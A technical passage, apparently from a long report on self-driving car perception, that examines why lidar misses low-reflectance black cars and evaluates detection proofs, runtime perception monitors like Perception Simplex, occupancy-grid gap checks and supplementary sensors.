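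The 7,565 labels are not independent trials, because the same vehicle can be labeled in several frames, and one vehicle has ten labels. If they were independent, the absence of misses would put the miss rate below 0.04% with 95% confidence. If each of the 16 scenes is one trial instead, the upper bound α on the fraction of scenes with a miss comes from (1 − α)^16 = 0.05 and is 17%, or about one scene in six.

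This assumes that the hand inspection was right in every case. If one of the 163 candidates was a real miss, the limit rises to 26%. Neither figure applies to black cars in particular, because Bansal and colleagues did not record the vehicles' colours. If only five of the scenes had included a black car in the vehicle's path, the limit for such scenes would be 45%.

The labels may also leave out cars that returned no light, as in nuScenes. Bansal and colleagues do not describe how Waymo's annotators drew the labels. If the annotators worked mainly from the point cloud, such a car could be absent from the 98,224 labels, and the test would then not count the algorithm's failure to detect it.

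This kind of test is therefore good evidence that the algorithm's rules work on real returns from kerbs, slopes and oddly shaped vehicles, but weak evidence for C1, because an object that breaches C1 tends to be missing from the labels as well as from the lidar data. The scans of parked black cars suggested earlier would test C1 directly if the team also counted the pulses that did not come back.

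### Replacing C1 with a minimum reflectance

C1, the assumption that every beam returns, can be relaxed without being dropped. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the same group's follow-up that uses Depth Clustering to check a neural network, relaxes it for bad weather by applying it over a shorter range. That range is the lidar's clear-air range divided by the factor by which the air's attenuation has increased.

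They offer this only as a rule of thumb, and it is extremely cautious. They give typical attenuation values of 0.1 for clear air, 1 for haze and 10 for fog, so under the rule a lidar that reaches 100 m in clear air would reach 10 m in haze and 1 m in fog. The rule is so cautious because it assumes that the air causes all the signal loss in clear conditions, when most of the loss comes from the light spreading out. If the attenuation values are per kilometre, the full range law gives about 57 m in the same fog. The idea of a shorter guaranteed range is still useful, and a manufacturer could apply it to paint.

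The new constraint would require a return only from surfaces above a minimum effective reflectance, ρ_min, and only within a range that suits it. "Effective" here means that the figure includes the loss of light when the surface is tilted. Suppose the manufacturer has measured a range R_ref on a target with reflectance ρ_ref. By the range law, the guaranteed distance for an obstacle of height h is then

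D_guar = min(D_geom(h), k R_ref √(ρ_min / ρ_ref))

The first term, D_geom(h), is the distance within which Theorem 1 guarantees detection of an obstacle of height h. The second is the distance within which the surface reflects enough light back. With the Waymo beam angles, D_geom(h) is at least 75 m for a car, so the car's paint will usually limit the detection distance.

The factor k is needed because Guo's maximum range is the distance at which half the pulses register, whereas C1 requires all of them. Because noise is random, no distance guarantees that every pulse registers, so the manufacturer has to choose a share such as 99.9%. For 99.9% of pulses to exceed Guo's threshold of five standard deviations of the noise, the average signal has to be about 8.1 standard deviations, so k is √(5/8.1), or 0.79.

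The table applies the bound to the lidar that reaches 200 m on a surface with 80% reflectance. The speeds are calculated for a wet road, assuming a deceleration of 5 m/s² and a delay of half a second.

| Black surface with 4% reflectance | Distance | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|
| Facing the lidar, half of pulses register | 45 m | 68 km/h |
| Facing the lidar, 99.9% register | 35 m | 59 km/h |
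| Matt and tilted 60°, 99.9% register | 25 m | 49 km/h |

Such a bound would be more useful than C1 because an engineer can check it. It specifies a measurable property of the car, a distance and a speed limit. It is somewhat stricter than necessary, because the theorem needs only two neighbouring returns in a column, not all of them. A more careful version could use the probability of getting enough pairs to cover 75% of the car's width, and might allow a few more metres.

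Choosing ρ_min is the hard part. Gloss and dirt affect reflectance, so the manufacturer would have to measure real panels and use the lowest results. Bansal and colleagues imagine a road safety rule that sets a minimum height for all vehicles and structures on the road. Regulators could set a similar minimum for near-infrared reflectance, but it would not cover cars already in traffic.

Without such a rule, ρ_min has to come from a survey of cars on the road. If the survey showed that 99% of cars exceeded the chosen value, the proof would apply to those cars, and the safety case would have to cover the other 1% separately. The guarantee would then be partly statistical, like the trial counts it was meant to improve on, but surveying paint is much easier than recording hundreds of dangerous approaches.

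### Proofs about neural networks

Bansal and colleagues support their doubts about proofs for neural networks by noting that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so every known method can take extremely long in the worst case. Researchers have since improved the verification tools, and an annual competition compares them.

In the competition, each problem consists of a network, a condition on its input, a condition on its output and a time limit. A typical problem includes a network that recognises handwritten digits, one image, and a small limit on how much each pixel may change. The tool must prove that no permitted change alters the recognised digit, or find one that does. A correct answer scores 10 points, a wrong answer scores −150, and running out of time scores 0.

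*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems that year. Eleven teams entered in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still describes the verification of neural networks as an open problem.

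The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower limits on the values each layer of the network can take across all permitted inputs. If the limits on the final output are tight enough, they prove the property. If not, the tool splits the problem into cases and calculates tighter limits for each. It runs on graphics processors and supports many kinds of network, including those with convolutional layers, which PointPillars uses. But the number of cases can grow very quickly with the size of the network and the range of permitted inputs.

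A proof about one image and its close neighbours is also much narrower than Theorem 1, which covers every upright obstacle of sufficient height at a given distance. To match the theorem, a tool would have to consider every point cloud that a car at that distance could produce, for all body shapes, angles and backgrounds. Defining this set precisely may be as hard as the proof itself. Depth Clustering avoids this problem because its decision depends on only a few neighbouring returns in one column.

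Rounding errors are another complication, because a proof usually treats numbers as exact while the software that runs the network rounds them. Ladner and colleagues describe new rules for 2026 for judging answers so close to the boundary that rounding decides them. The proof for Depth Clustering has a larger margin for rounding error, at least for an obstacle with two returns, since a change of at least 45° is far above a threshold of 10°.

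Researchers often test lidar detectors by searching for harmful changes instead of proving that there are none, so the result depends heavily on which attacks they try. In the study by Chandorkar and colleagues, one attack that needed no access to the network's internals typically reduced performance by less than 2.6%, far less than CenterPoint's loss from moved points, described earlier. A team that tried only the weaker attack might have concluded that the detector was robust.

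Better tools would not solve the problem of C1. A proof about a learned detector has to specify which inputs it covers, and for a dark car this means specifying which beams return. If the proof had to cover the case where none of the beams that hit the car return, the only sign of the car in the point cloud would be the missing returns from the road and objects it hides.

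## Using a hand-designed detector to check a learned one

A manufacturer can run a hand-designed detector alongside the neural network that drives the vehicle and compare their outputs. If the hand-designed detector reports an obstacle in the vehicle's path and the network does not, the vehicle brakes. Engineers can also compare the two after a drive, on unlabelled recordings, and inspect the disagreements for objects the network may have missed.

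For any object on the road, the comparison has four possible outcomes:

| Learned detector | Hand-designed detector | Effect in the vehicle | Effect in recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects it | Detects it | None, the planner already has the object | Nothing to inspect |
| Misses it | Detects it | Vehicle brakes if a collision is possible | Possible miss by the network |
| Detects it | Misses it | None, the planner already has the object | Possible miss by the check |
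| Misses it | Misses it | Vehicle drives on | Nothing to inspect |

When both detectors miss an object, their outputs are the same as for an empty road. This always happens with a black car that returns no light, because both detectors use the same point cloud.

Comparing two lidar detectors can reveal misses caused by the algorithm but not those caused by the sensor. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) also distinguishes between these two kinds of miss, and *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) notes that checking for missed objects requires a redundant sensor source.

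### How Perception Simplex decides to brake

*Perception Simplex* is the most detailed design for a runtime check. Bansal and colleagues use Depth Clustering, the algorithm from their proof, to monitor a complete driving system. The name comes from an older design for control systems, in which a simple, reliable controller takes over from a complex one when necessary.

The 2023 version has two layers. The mission layer is ordinary driving software, in this case Baidu's Apollo 5.0, which uses neural networks to detect objects and plans the route. The safety layer has no learned parts. Whenever either layer updates its detections, the safety layer goes through these steps:

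1. It takes each obstacle that Depth Clustering found and checks whether the mission layer's detections cover it.
2. If they don't, it works out where the obstacle could move, given its position, speed and greatest possible acceleration. It then checks whether this area overlaps the vehicle's planned path during the time the vehicle needs to stop.
3. If the areas overlap, it applies the emergency brake. Otherwise it leaves the mission layer in control.

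The safety layer releases the brake once the mission layer detects the obstacle, even if the vehicle then hits it. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps into the road. Hitting the deer may be better than swerving into another car, and the safety layer cannot compare the two outcomes.

The safety layer also limits the vehicle's speed. Theorem 4 of the paper guarantees that the vehicle will not hit a stationary obstacle that the mission layer missed, provided the constraints of the detectability model hold and the speed stays below this limit. The limit follows from the formula for permitted speed in the section on simulations, using the longest computing delay and the distance available for stopping. The paper prints one term inside the square root that its derivation puts outside. Bansal and colleagues calculate the distance available for stopping by subtracting a safety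 margin from either the lidar's range or the distance at which the algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of the required height, whichever is shorter.

For their simulated vehicle, they assumed a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 seconds and an obstacle 0.75 m high, about the height of a saloon car's back. This gave a speed limit of 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h, which corresponds to a guaranteed detection distance of about 21 m, although the simulated lidar has a range of 100 m. The lidar has 32 beams spread over about 41°, so neighbouring beams are half a metre apart at 21 m.

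The assumed delay is too short. The theorem requires the worst-case delay, which was 38 milliseconds for Depth Clustering and 10 milliseconds for the rest of the safety layer in the paper's measurements. Using these figures lowers the limit only to 63 km/h, but a total delay of half a second, including the wait for a new scan and for the brakes to act, would lower it to 52 km/h.

The calculation shortens the lidar's range in fog but not for dark paint. If the 100 m range is for a surface with 80% reflectance, the lidar would reliably detect black paint with 4% reflectance only up to about 18 m, and the speed limit would fall from 64 to 58 km/h. The drop is small because the wide beam spacing already keeps the limit low. If the beams were closer together, black paint could determine the limit.

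### A simulation with faults but full returns

Bansal and colleagues tested the design in a driving simulator. The vehicle started at 5 to 40 m/s with a stationary car 10 to 100 m ahead in its path. They ran each combination of distance and speed ten times in each of three set-ups, 2,400 runs in total. In the first, the mission layer drove alone. In the second, the vehicle braked from the start, which gave the best result that braking could achieve. In the third, the full system ran while the team injected detection faults into the mission layer's list of objects.

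At starting speeds below 17.71 m/s, the runs with injected faults had the same outcomes as those that braked from the start. This supports the theorem, but only three of the eight starting speeds were below the limit, and none was close to it. The fastest of the three, 15 m/s, requires 15 m of braking, well within the guaranteed 21 m.

Above the limit, the runs with injected faults ended in more collisions than those in which the vehicle braked from the start. Some vehicles still stopped in time, partly because a beam happened to hit the car beyond the guaranteed distance. In other runs, a false detection made the vehicle brake early.

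The injected faults changed only the mission layer's output, not the lidar returns, so Depth Clustering still had all the points it needed. The test therefore covered only cases in which the learned detector misses an object that the hand-designed one can detect. To simulate a dark car, the team would have had to delete the car's returns before either detector received them.

Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot directly overcome the lidar's limits, which they exclude through constraint C1. They suggest adding other types of sensors with algorithms that can also be verified.

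The group's follow-up, *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), does not test dark objects either. It assumes that every sensor works correctly, and its main tests take place in daylight and clear weather. A lidar that works correctly can still record nothing from a black car, so this assumption does not rule out missing one.

One of the paper's theorems represents the driving software as a network of components through which faults can spread. If the safety layer uses the output of a learned component that also feeds the learned obstacle detector, a fault in that component can affect both, and the guarantee no longer holds. The paper therefore forbids such connections. It doesn't apply the theorem to missing lidar returns, but the lidar also feeds both detectors. When it records nothing from a car, both detectors can miss it, and the guarantee fails for the same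 reason.

### How much a shared blind spot costs

Redundancy is attractive because the probabilities of independent failures multiply. Suppose the learned detector misses 1 object in 1,000 and the hand-designed detector misses 1 in 100 of the objects that return light. If their misses were independent and every object returned light, both would miss only 1 object in 100,000.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) relies on this kind of argument. It aims for at most one accident caused by the automated vehicle per billion hours, which would take more than a billion hours of driving to test directly. To avoid that much driving, it assumes that some pairs of sensors have completely uncorrelated errors. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) similarly says that combining several neural networks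 could help if their errors are independent or only weakly correlated. Two algorithms that use the same lidar do not meet this condition for dark objects.

Let p be the learned detector's miss rate, q the check's miss rate for objects that return light, and s the share of the learned detector's misses that are objects with no returns. The check misses all the objects with no returns and a share q of the others, so

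P(both miss) = p × (s + (1 − s)q)

With p = 0.001, q = 0.01 and s = 0.2, this gives 0.001 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.000208, or about 1 in 4,800. This is 21 times the rate under independence. The table shows how the result depends on s:

| Share of the network's misses with no returns | Both miss | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100,000 | the same |
| 1% | 1 in 50,000 | 2 times |
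| 5% | 1 in 17,000 | 6 times |
| 20% | 1 in 4,800 | 21 times |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 51 times |

The check is still worth having in the 20% case, since it catches nearly four-fifths of the objects the network misses. Improving it further would hardly help, because even a check that never missed an object with returns would lower the joint miss rate only to 1 in 5,000.

These figures may still be too optimistic. They assume that, among objects with returns, the check is no more likely to miss an object if the network missed it too. But both detectors have trouble with objects that return only a few points. If the check missed 10% of the objects that had returns but were missed by the network, the joint miss rate would be about 1 in 3,600.

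Many nuScenes objects in plain view have no lidar points, so at long range, well over a fifth of misses could have no returns.

Engineers cannot work out the joint miss rate from the comparison alone, because it does not count the objects that both detectors miss. Among a million objects with the rates in the example, both detectors find 989,010, the network alone finds 9,990, the check alone finds 792, and both miss 208.

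The number of objects that both detectors missed can be estimated with a standard statistical method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations from two rounds of captures. It multiplies the two disagreement counts and divides by the number of objects that both detectors found. Here it gives 792 × 9,990 / 989,010, or about 8. This covers the objects with returns that both detectors missed, but none of the 200 that returned no light. A safety case that used this estimate would understate the joint misses by a factor of 26.

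### What the check can catch

A hand-designed detector is most useful for objects that return plenty of light but look unlike anything in the network's training data. *TUM autonomous motorsport* (2022) describes software for a driverless race car whose network was trained only on examples of race vehicles. The team added a clustering algorithm, which needs no training examples, to detect debris on the track as well. The algorithm runs 20 times a second on one processor core.

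*Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) describes a similar benefit in a simulated valet-parking system at the car-parts manufacturer Denso. The trained detector usually failed to recognise animals, which were not in its training data. A separate monitor, using depth and motion estimates from the camera images, raised the risk level and stopped the car. The paper gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

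Better figures come from Intel, where Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues (2022) built a lidar monitor for PointPillars and tested it on recordings from Lyft, as described in *Safe Perception*. Its main filter uses rules much like those of Depth Clustering, but also treats points well above the road as part of an obstacle, up to the height at which the vehicle could pass underneath. Two learned filters, one using the lidar data and the other the camera images, can then add points the rules were unsure about to the obstacles, but cannot remove any that the rules clearly identified as part of one.

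Buerkle and colleagues counted only objects on the road up to 36 m ahead and 8.5 m to the side, 3,046 in all. They varied the confidence that PointPillars needed to report a box:

| Confidence threshold | Misses, PointPillars alone | False alarms, PointPillars alone | Misses with monitor | False alarms with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 224 | 4 | 179 |
| 0.3 | 34 | 45 | 4 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 9 | 4 | 62 |
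| 0.8 | 542 | 0 | 4 | 58 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor prevented 86 misses and added 53 false alarms. It also made the system much less sensitive to the threshold. In one scene without the monitor, raising the threshold by 0.1 made PointPillars miss a truck directly in front of the vehicle.

PointPillars probably scored better in this test than it would on a new road. The team tested on about 5% of the frames from every scene and trained on the rest, so the network had already learned from nearly identical frames. This overlap affects the rule-based filter much less because it isn't trained on data, although the team chose its settings by hand.

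The test provides little evidence about dark cars. Buerkle and colleagues assume that every relevant object in plain view returns some light. They support this by showing that more than 99.8% of the relevant labelled objects had more than two lidar points, and that those with none were completely hidden. But a black car with no returns might be missing from the count, as with the Waymo labels. The test area also ends at 36 m, about where the lidar in the earlier examples begins to lose pulses from black paint.

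The four remaining misses show how shared causes limit a check even at short range. All four objects were heavily hidden behind another vehicle, so Buerkle and colleagues reasonably consider them harmless. If PointPillars missed them too, the misses were far from independent, since independence would predict only about 0.1 shared misses at a threshold of 0.5.

The monitor may instead have deleted boxes that PointPillars had drawn correctly. At a threshold of 0.1, the combined system had fewer false alarms than PointPillars alone, so the monitor must have removed some boxes. Removing boxes helps with phantom objects but could be dangerous if the network has recognised a black car from a few faint points. Perception Simplex avoids this because its safety layer never deletes an object from the mission layer's list.

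### False alarms and needless braking

A check that brakes for obstacles that aren't there can cause a rear-end collision, and passengers will not put up with it for long. Even a very low false-alarm rate may be too high. At ten scans a second, a vehicle processes 36,000 an hour. If one scan in 10,000 contained a false obstacle in the vehicle's path, the check would brake more than three times an hour. Limiting false braking to once in 100 hours would require no more than one such scan in 3.6 million.

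Buerkle and colleagues traced their false alarms to low branches, roadside plants and spray behind vehicles on wet roads. They argue that spray matters little because a real vehicle is just ahead of the spray, so a false alarm would only make the automated vehicle keep a slightly longer distance. This is reasonable when following a car in the same lane, but spray can also drift across from a lorry in the next lane.

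The rules can also mistake the bottom of a ramp for an obstacle, because the steepness changes suddenly there. Buerkle and colleagues treat a surface as road up to an incline of 5°, and Bansal and colleagues allow a change of 10°. An abrupt ramp with a 15% gradient (about 8.5°) would exceed the 5° limit but not the 10° one.

A higher angle threshold reduces false alarms on slopes but makes low obstacles harder to detect. In the earlier example, where the obstacle is 3 m beyond the last road return, lowering the threshold to 5° would reduce the height at which a single return is enough for detection from 53 cm to 26 cm.

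Waiting for several scans to agree removes brief false alarms, such as those from a burst of spray, but not persistent ones, such as those from a branch. Waiting for two further scans would also add a delay of 0.2 seconds and lower the speed limit in Perception Simplex from 64 to 59 km/h.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies a monitor to a camera detector. It uses the stopped-car case from Salay and colleagues, in which 14 missed frames in a row can lead to a crash. A check in that situation has to produce its result early enough to leave time for braking.

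Engineers can also ignore clusters with few points. *HALO* (2025) describes a driverless racing system that combines clustering, a neural network and radar, and discards clusters below a set number of points. The paper warns that the system may miss a vehicle if this number is too high. Discarding small clusters is therefore a poor remedy where black cars are near the limit of the lidar's range.

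The best-measured remedy for needless braking is to use the position of the lanes. In the 2023 version of *Perception Simplex*, Bansal and colleagues tested needless braking with one obstacle in the next lane, which the vehicle approached from a starting speed of 1 m/s. The safety layer caused some extra braking but hardly changed the vehicle's speed. *Synergistic Simplex* reported harder tests in 2026, with the obstacle closer to the vehicle's lane and a learned driving model that had missed it. The older design completed only one run in ten because in the others the vehicle stopped for an obstacle that was not in its way.

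The new design lets the safety layer use the learned model's lane markings. The layer brakes for an obstacle in the vehicle's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything farther away. The new design completed seven of ten runs. In ten runs with an obstacle in the vehicle's lane, both designs avoided every collision, while the learned model alone collided in all ten.

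In a related test, the safety layer could send the positions of missed obstacles back to a planner, which could then steer around them. The vehicle completed 29 of 39 runs in which the obstacle was in its lane.

Using lane markings also adds a risk, because the safety layer might dismiss an obstacle that is in the vehicle's lane. Bansal and colleagues show that if lane detection and obstacle detection fail together, the new design can be more likely to fail than the old one. They treat the two functions as independent because neither uses the other's output. But the same learned model performs both, using the same camera and lidar data, so they could well fail together in bad weather.

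### Searching recordings for misses

False alarms matter much less offline, where they take up a few seconds of an engineer's time instead of causing an emergency stop. *CODA* shows how offline checking can work on a large scale. It started with about a million scenes, which it treated as unlabelled, and grouped the lidar points into crude clusters. Software projected the clusters onto the camera images, removed those that mostly covered background such as buildings and plants, and then removed those that matched a box from a learned camera detector.

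People inspected the roughly 10% of scenes that remained and kept 1,057, or about one in every hundred. This yield is low, but the team did not have to look through the other 900,000 scenes.

Comparing the clusters with a detector's output has an advantage over comparing them with labels. Removing every cluster that matched a labelled car would also have removed the labelled cars that the detector missed, and the team wanted to keep these hard cases. However, its software also discarded very small or distant clusters, which a search for dark cars would have to keep.

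Treating the clusters as ground truth would give the wrong miss rate for the network. In the example with a million objects, the check finds 989,802, and the network misses 792 of them. The calculated miss rate would be 0.08% instead of the true 0.1%, and it would leave out all the dark objects. False clusters would raise the calculated rate. When the clusters and the network disagree, it is better to have a person look at the camera image and decide what was there.

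Engineers can work backwards offline from a closer scan to find some dark cars that both detectors missed, as suggested earlier for labelling. If the detectors disagree about a parked car at close range, engineers can count the earlier scans in which neither detector found it. This does not work for a car that never came close enough, or for one that the network detected as soon as the car returned light, since the two detectors might never disagree about it. Tracing back every car that either detector eventually finds would solve the second problem but take more work.

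### Learned monitors and the missing test on dark objects

Other runtime monitors check for signs of error inside the network instead of running a second detector. In the most recent measured example, *TRIM* (October 2026), Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati trained a small network to predict when the lidar detector CenterPoint had missed something. For each scan, they summarised the values inside CenterPoint's layers with simple statistics such as the average and the maximum. The monitor then processed four labelled frames covering 1.5 seconds.

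They tested it on the nuScenes validation scenes, counting objects up to 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to either side. CenterPoint missed at least one object in 918 of the 6,019 frames. Given one frame with a miss and one without, the monitor gave the higher score to the frame with the miss about 70% of the time, compared with 69% for a version that examined only one frame. The table shows how many false alarms this produced:

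| Frames with a miss that raised an alarm | Frames without a miss that raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

A vehicle could not brake on such alarms, and Yatbaz and colleagues describe the monitor as a supporting signal, not a standalone safety mechanism. It may be more useful for choosing recordings to inspect. When the monitor is set to flag half of the frames that contain a miss, about 27% of the frames it flags contain one, compared with 15% of all frames.

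A monitor that flagged frames where CenterPoint's own highest confidence score was low did worse than chance at detecting misses, probably because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, and so more high scores.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) also argues against relying only on signals from inside the detector. Its monitor uses a foundation model (a large network trained on broad data) to predict when the detector misses people, so it can raise an alarm even when the detector's internal values look normal.

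No one appears to have published a test of any such monitor on black cars or other low-reflectance objects. The nuScenes results cannot replace such a test, because the dataset's labels leave out many objects without lidar returns. A monitor that uses several scans might detect a black car near the limit of the lidar's range, where its points appear in some scans but not others, but Yatbaz and colleagues did not examine this case.

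The tests proposed earlier, in which the vehicle approaches parked black cars on a closed road, would serve this purpose with little extra work. The team would run the learned detector, the hand-designed check and any learned monitor on the same recordings. Because the team would know where each car was parked, it could report all four outcomes at every distance, including how often both detectors missed the car while the vehicle still had room to stop.

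## Checks based on missing returns and on other sensors

A black car that returns no light to the lidar still leaves a gap in the point cloud, because it blocks pulses that would otherwise have reached the road or a wall behind it, and some of them would have come back. Software can look for this gap even when a detector has no points from the car. *Using 3-D LiDAR Data for Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) reports a similar loss of returns from a person. The participant wore a reflective vest over black cotton clothes, and the lidar recorded points only from the vest.

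A vehicle can also look for the car with radar, an ordinary camera or a thermal camera. None of these needs a laser pulse to come back, but each works poorly in some situations, including some where lidar does too.

### Free, occupied and unknown space

To notice a gap, the software has to keep track of which parts of the road the lidar has checked. An occupancy grid does this by dividing the surroundings into small cells. *Grid-Centric Traffic Scenario Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes the usual ray model, in which the software follows each pulse from the lidar to its return. The software raises the probability of an obstacle in cells near the return and lowers it in cells between the lidar and the return, because the light passed through them. The cells behind the return stay unknown.

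*Categorized Grid and Unknown Space Causes for LiDAR-based Dynamic Occupancy Grids* (Jiménez-Bermejo, Godoy and colleagues, 2024) gives each cell three numbers that add up to 1: the evidence that the cell is occupied, the evidence that it is free, and what remains unknown. A cell counts as occupied or free only if the evidence passes a threshold.

A missing return is hard to interpret because the pulse may have gone into the open sky or hit a black car. *Static Free Space Detection with Laser Scanner using Occupancy Grid Maps* (Eraqi, Honer and Zuther, 2018) replaces each missing return with a "virtual" point at the distance of the nearest real point on either side, whichever is closer, and marks the space in front of it as free. If a black car stood 20 m ahead and the real points on both sides of it were 35 m away, this method would mark the car's position as free.

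*Mapless Online Detection of Dynamic Objects in 3D Lidar* (2018) takes the safer approach of not using missing returns as evidence of free space. Its software could not distinguish pulses that hit nothing from faulty returns, which were common on darker vehicles.

A planner can go further and treat all unknown space as not drivable. The vehicle then travels slowly enough to stop within the space it has confirmed as free. This protects against a black car that produces no returns, because the lidar never confirms the space the car occupies as free. The engineers need no information about the car's paint for this to work.

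The disadvantage is that the vehicle often has to drive slowly. In road tests with a four-beam lidar, Jiménez-Bermejo and colleagues found that the sensor could detect obstacles at distances too long for it to confirm that the road was free. Parked cars and signs also hide the space behind them. At one busy roundabout, a traffic sign hid part of the area that the vehicle had to check before entering.

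### A worked example of a gap

How far the lidar can confirm free space depends on how far away the road still returns light. On a flat road, the cosine of the incidence angle is H/R, where H is the lidar's height and R the distance. Putting this into the range law gives the distance at which half of the pulses from a matt road register:

R_road = ∛(R_ref² × ρ_road × H / ρ_ref)

The lidar from the earlier examples reaches 200 m on a surface with 80% reflectance. If it is 2.184 m above the road, the height Bansal and colleagues list for Waymo's main lidar, and the road reflects 20% of the light, R_road is about 28 m.

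Suppose that a car 1.8 m wide stands 20 m ahead and returns nothing. Its rear bumper is 27 cm above the road, and we ignore its wheels. If the lidar takes a measurement every 0.136°, the car spans 38 columns of the scan. The table shows six beams, 0.3° apart, that would hit the road 20 to 28 m away if the car weren't there.

| Beam meets an empty road at | Beam's height at 20 m | Expected road returns | Returns with the car there |
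|---|---|---|---|
| 20.8 m | 8 cm | 38 | 38 |
| 21.9 m | 19 cm | 38 | 38 |
| 23.1 m | 29 cm | 38 | 0 |
| 24.5 m | 40 cm | 38 | 0 |
| 26.0 m | 50 cm | 33 | 0 |
| 27.8 m | 61 cm | 20 | 0 |

The two lowest beams pass under the bumper and hit the road beneath the car. The other four should produce 129 returns on an empty road, but here they produce none. A simple rule could flag any car-sized stretch of lane where fewer than half of the expected returns arrive in two successive scans. Noise alone would almost never trigger it, because the empty-road count for these four beams would typically vary by only about four returns.

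The returns from under the car could make a planner treat the road as free to almost 2 m beyond the bumper. *Mapping LiDAR and Camera Measurements in a Dual Top-View Grid Representation* (2022) describes a suitable remedy, which is to count a cell as free only if a beam passes through it within a set band of heights. For cars, the band could run from 27 cm to 1.5 m. A road return at 28 m then confirms that no car is between about 9 and 24.5 m away in that direction.

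Assuming the same decelerations as before, a confirmed distance of 24.5 m and a delay of half a second, the vehicle could travel at 64 km/h on a dry road and 48 km/h on a wet one. To travel at 95 km/h on a wet road, it would need road returns from about 95 m away.

The example also shows that the gap check may be useful in only a narrow range of cases. A matt black car with 4% reflectance would return plenty of points at 20 m. It would drop out of the point cloud at around 45 m, but the road would already have dropped out by then. At 20 m, a surface loses half of its returns only if its effective reflectance is as low as 0.8%. A tilted glossy panel might be that dark, but ordinary matt paint would not. Fog does not make the check more useful, because it dims the road and the car equally at the same distance, and the road's signal is already weaker.

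Real asphalt probably returns more light than a matt surface, so manufacturers would have to measure R_road. If R_road were 60 m, the check could find matt black cars between about 45 and 53 m away.

In *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Hau, Demetriou and Lupu (2022) measured how well a gap search works on recorded data. They examined an area 10 m wide and 30 m long in front of the vehicle, divided a thin layer near the ground into 30 cm cubes, and grouped the empty ones. They then traced lines from these groups back to the lidar and looked along them for points that could belong to the obstacle causing the gap.

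In 7,480 KITTI scenes, the method matched 98.4% of 10,426 labelled objects. Most of the objects it missed were near the edge of the area, so their gaps fell outside it. Hau and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 11.9%, mostly from real but unlabelled objects such as road dividers and traffic lights. The average error in distance was 1.8 m.

These figures do not apply to a black car with no returns. The method needs points on an obstacle to locate it, and the labels it had to match may leave out cars without points. It also took 36.5 seconds per scene, so it suits only searching recordings. Hau and colleagues suggest a faster version that would locate obstacles from the gaps alone, and a check for black cars would need that version.

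### Other causes of gaps

*A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) notes that a gap search can flag lidar noise or sensor limits as an object. In one scene, Jiménez-Bermejo and colleagues found that a slope, not an obstacle, had caused a large unknown area in the road ahead. The slope made the beams hit the ground sooner than expected. An accurate map of road heights would let the software correct the expected returns.

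Dark asphalt is harder. In the worked example, a road with 5% reflectance instead of 20% would produce returns only up to about 18 m, so a freshly laid patch starting 20 m ahead would look much like a black car. Returns from beyond the gap can sometimes distinguish the two. A car 1.5 m high and 3.9 m long would block this lidar's view of the road between 20 m and about 76 m, so a return from the road at 40 m would rule out such a car. A return from the lower part of a wall behind the gap would also rule it out.

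Water can remove returns from the whole lane. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022) explains that a wet road reflects much of the light away like a mirror, and names this as the main cause of lost road points in a set of bad-weather recordings. *Robo3D* (2023) uses the same idea to simulate wet roads by deleting each road return whose intensity falls below the noise level. A gap check cannot pick out a car on such a road. A planner that treats unknown space as not drivable would still slow down, but it would do so whether or not a car was there.

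A puddle may also add points. *Detection and Utilization of Reflections in LiDAR Scans* (2024) describes how light reflected from glass can hit another object and return along the same path. If a puddle did this, the lidar would place the object on the beam's original straight line, below the road surface. Points below the road are a clue that the gap comes from water, but they don't rule out a black car standing behind the puddle.

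Mirrors cause similar confusion, and here there are recent measurements. A flat mirror at the roadside blocks the view behind it and can make a copy of a real object, a phantom, appear in the point cloud. Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorGuard*, built a filter that removes phantoms using three clues:

- The points lie behind a flat surface and within its outline, as seen from the lidar.
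- The surface is opaque, so they cannot be direct returns.
- They are dim, because the mirror weakens the light on the way out and again on the way back.

On nine recordings with a real mirror, the filter removed 96.31% of the phantom returns, and 98.30% of the returns it removed were phantoms. It wrongly removed 483 of 22.9 million other returns. In simulated drives, the vehicle stopped for the phantom in all 20 runs without the filter and in none of the 20 with it. In five more runs without the filter, a following car crashed into the stopped vehicle every time.

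Using dimness to identify phantoms could put dark cars at risk. The recorded phantoms were only about 15% as bright as their surroundings, but a filter that deleted every dim point would also delete points from black paint and dark asphalt. MirrorGuard uses dimness only to check points that appear behind a suspected mirror. In a simulated test, it kept all the returns from a car as dim as the phantom if the car was at least 3 m from the phantom.

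MirrorGuard looks for points that should not be there, not for missing ones, so it cannot find a black car. Bouferroum and colleagues have not yet run a dedicated test on wet roads and glass facades. The filter also delays about 5% of the points in each scan, which reach the driving software 0.73 seconds after the scan instead of 0.13. If a vehicle combined MirrorGuard with a gap check, the occupancy grid would have to mark the space behind the mirror as unknown, not free.

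### Radar, cameras and thermal cameras

Radar uses radio waves, which a car's metal body reflects regardless of its colour. In the scale-car measurements described earlier, black walls cut the lidar's range sharply but not the radar's. Radar also works at night and is much less sensitive to fog.

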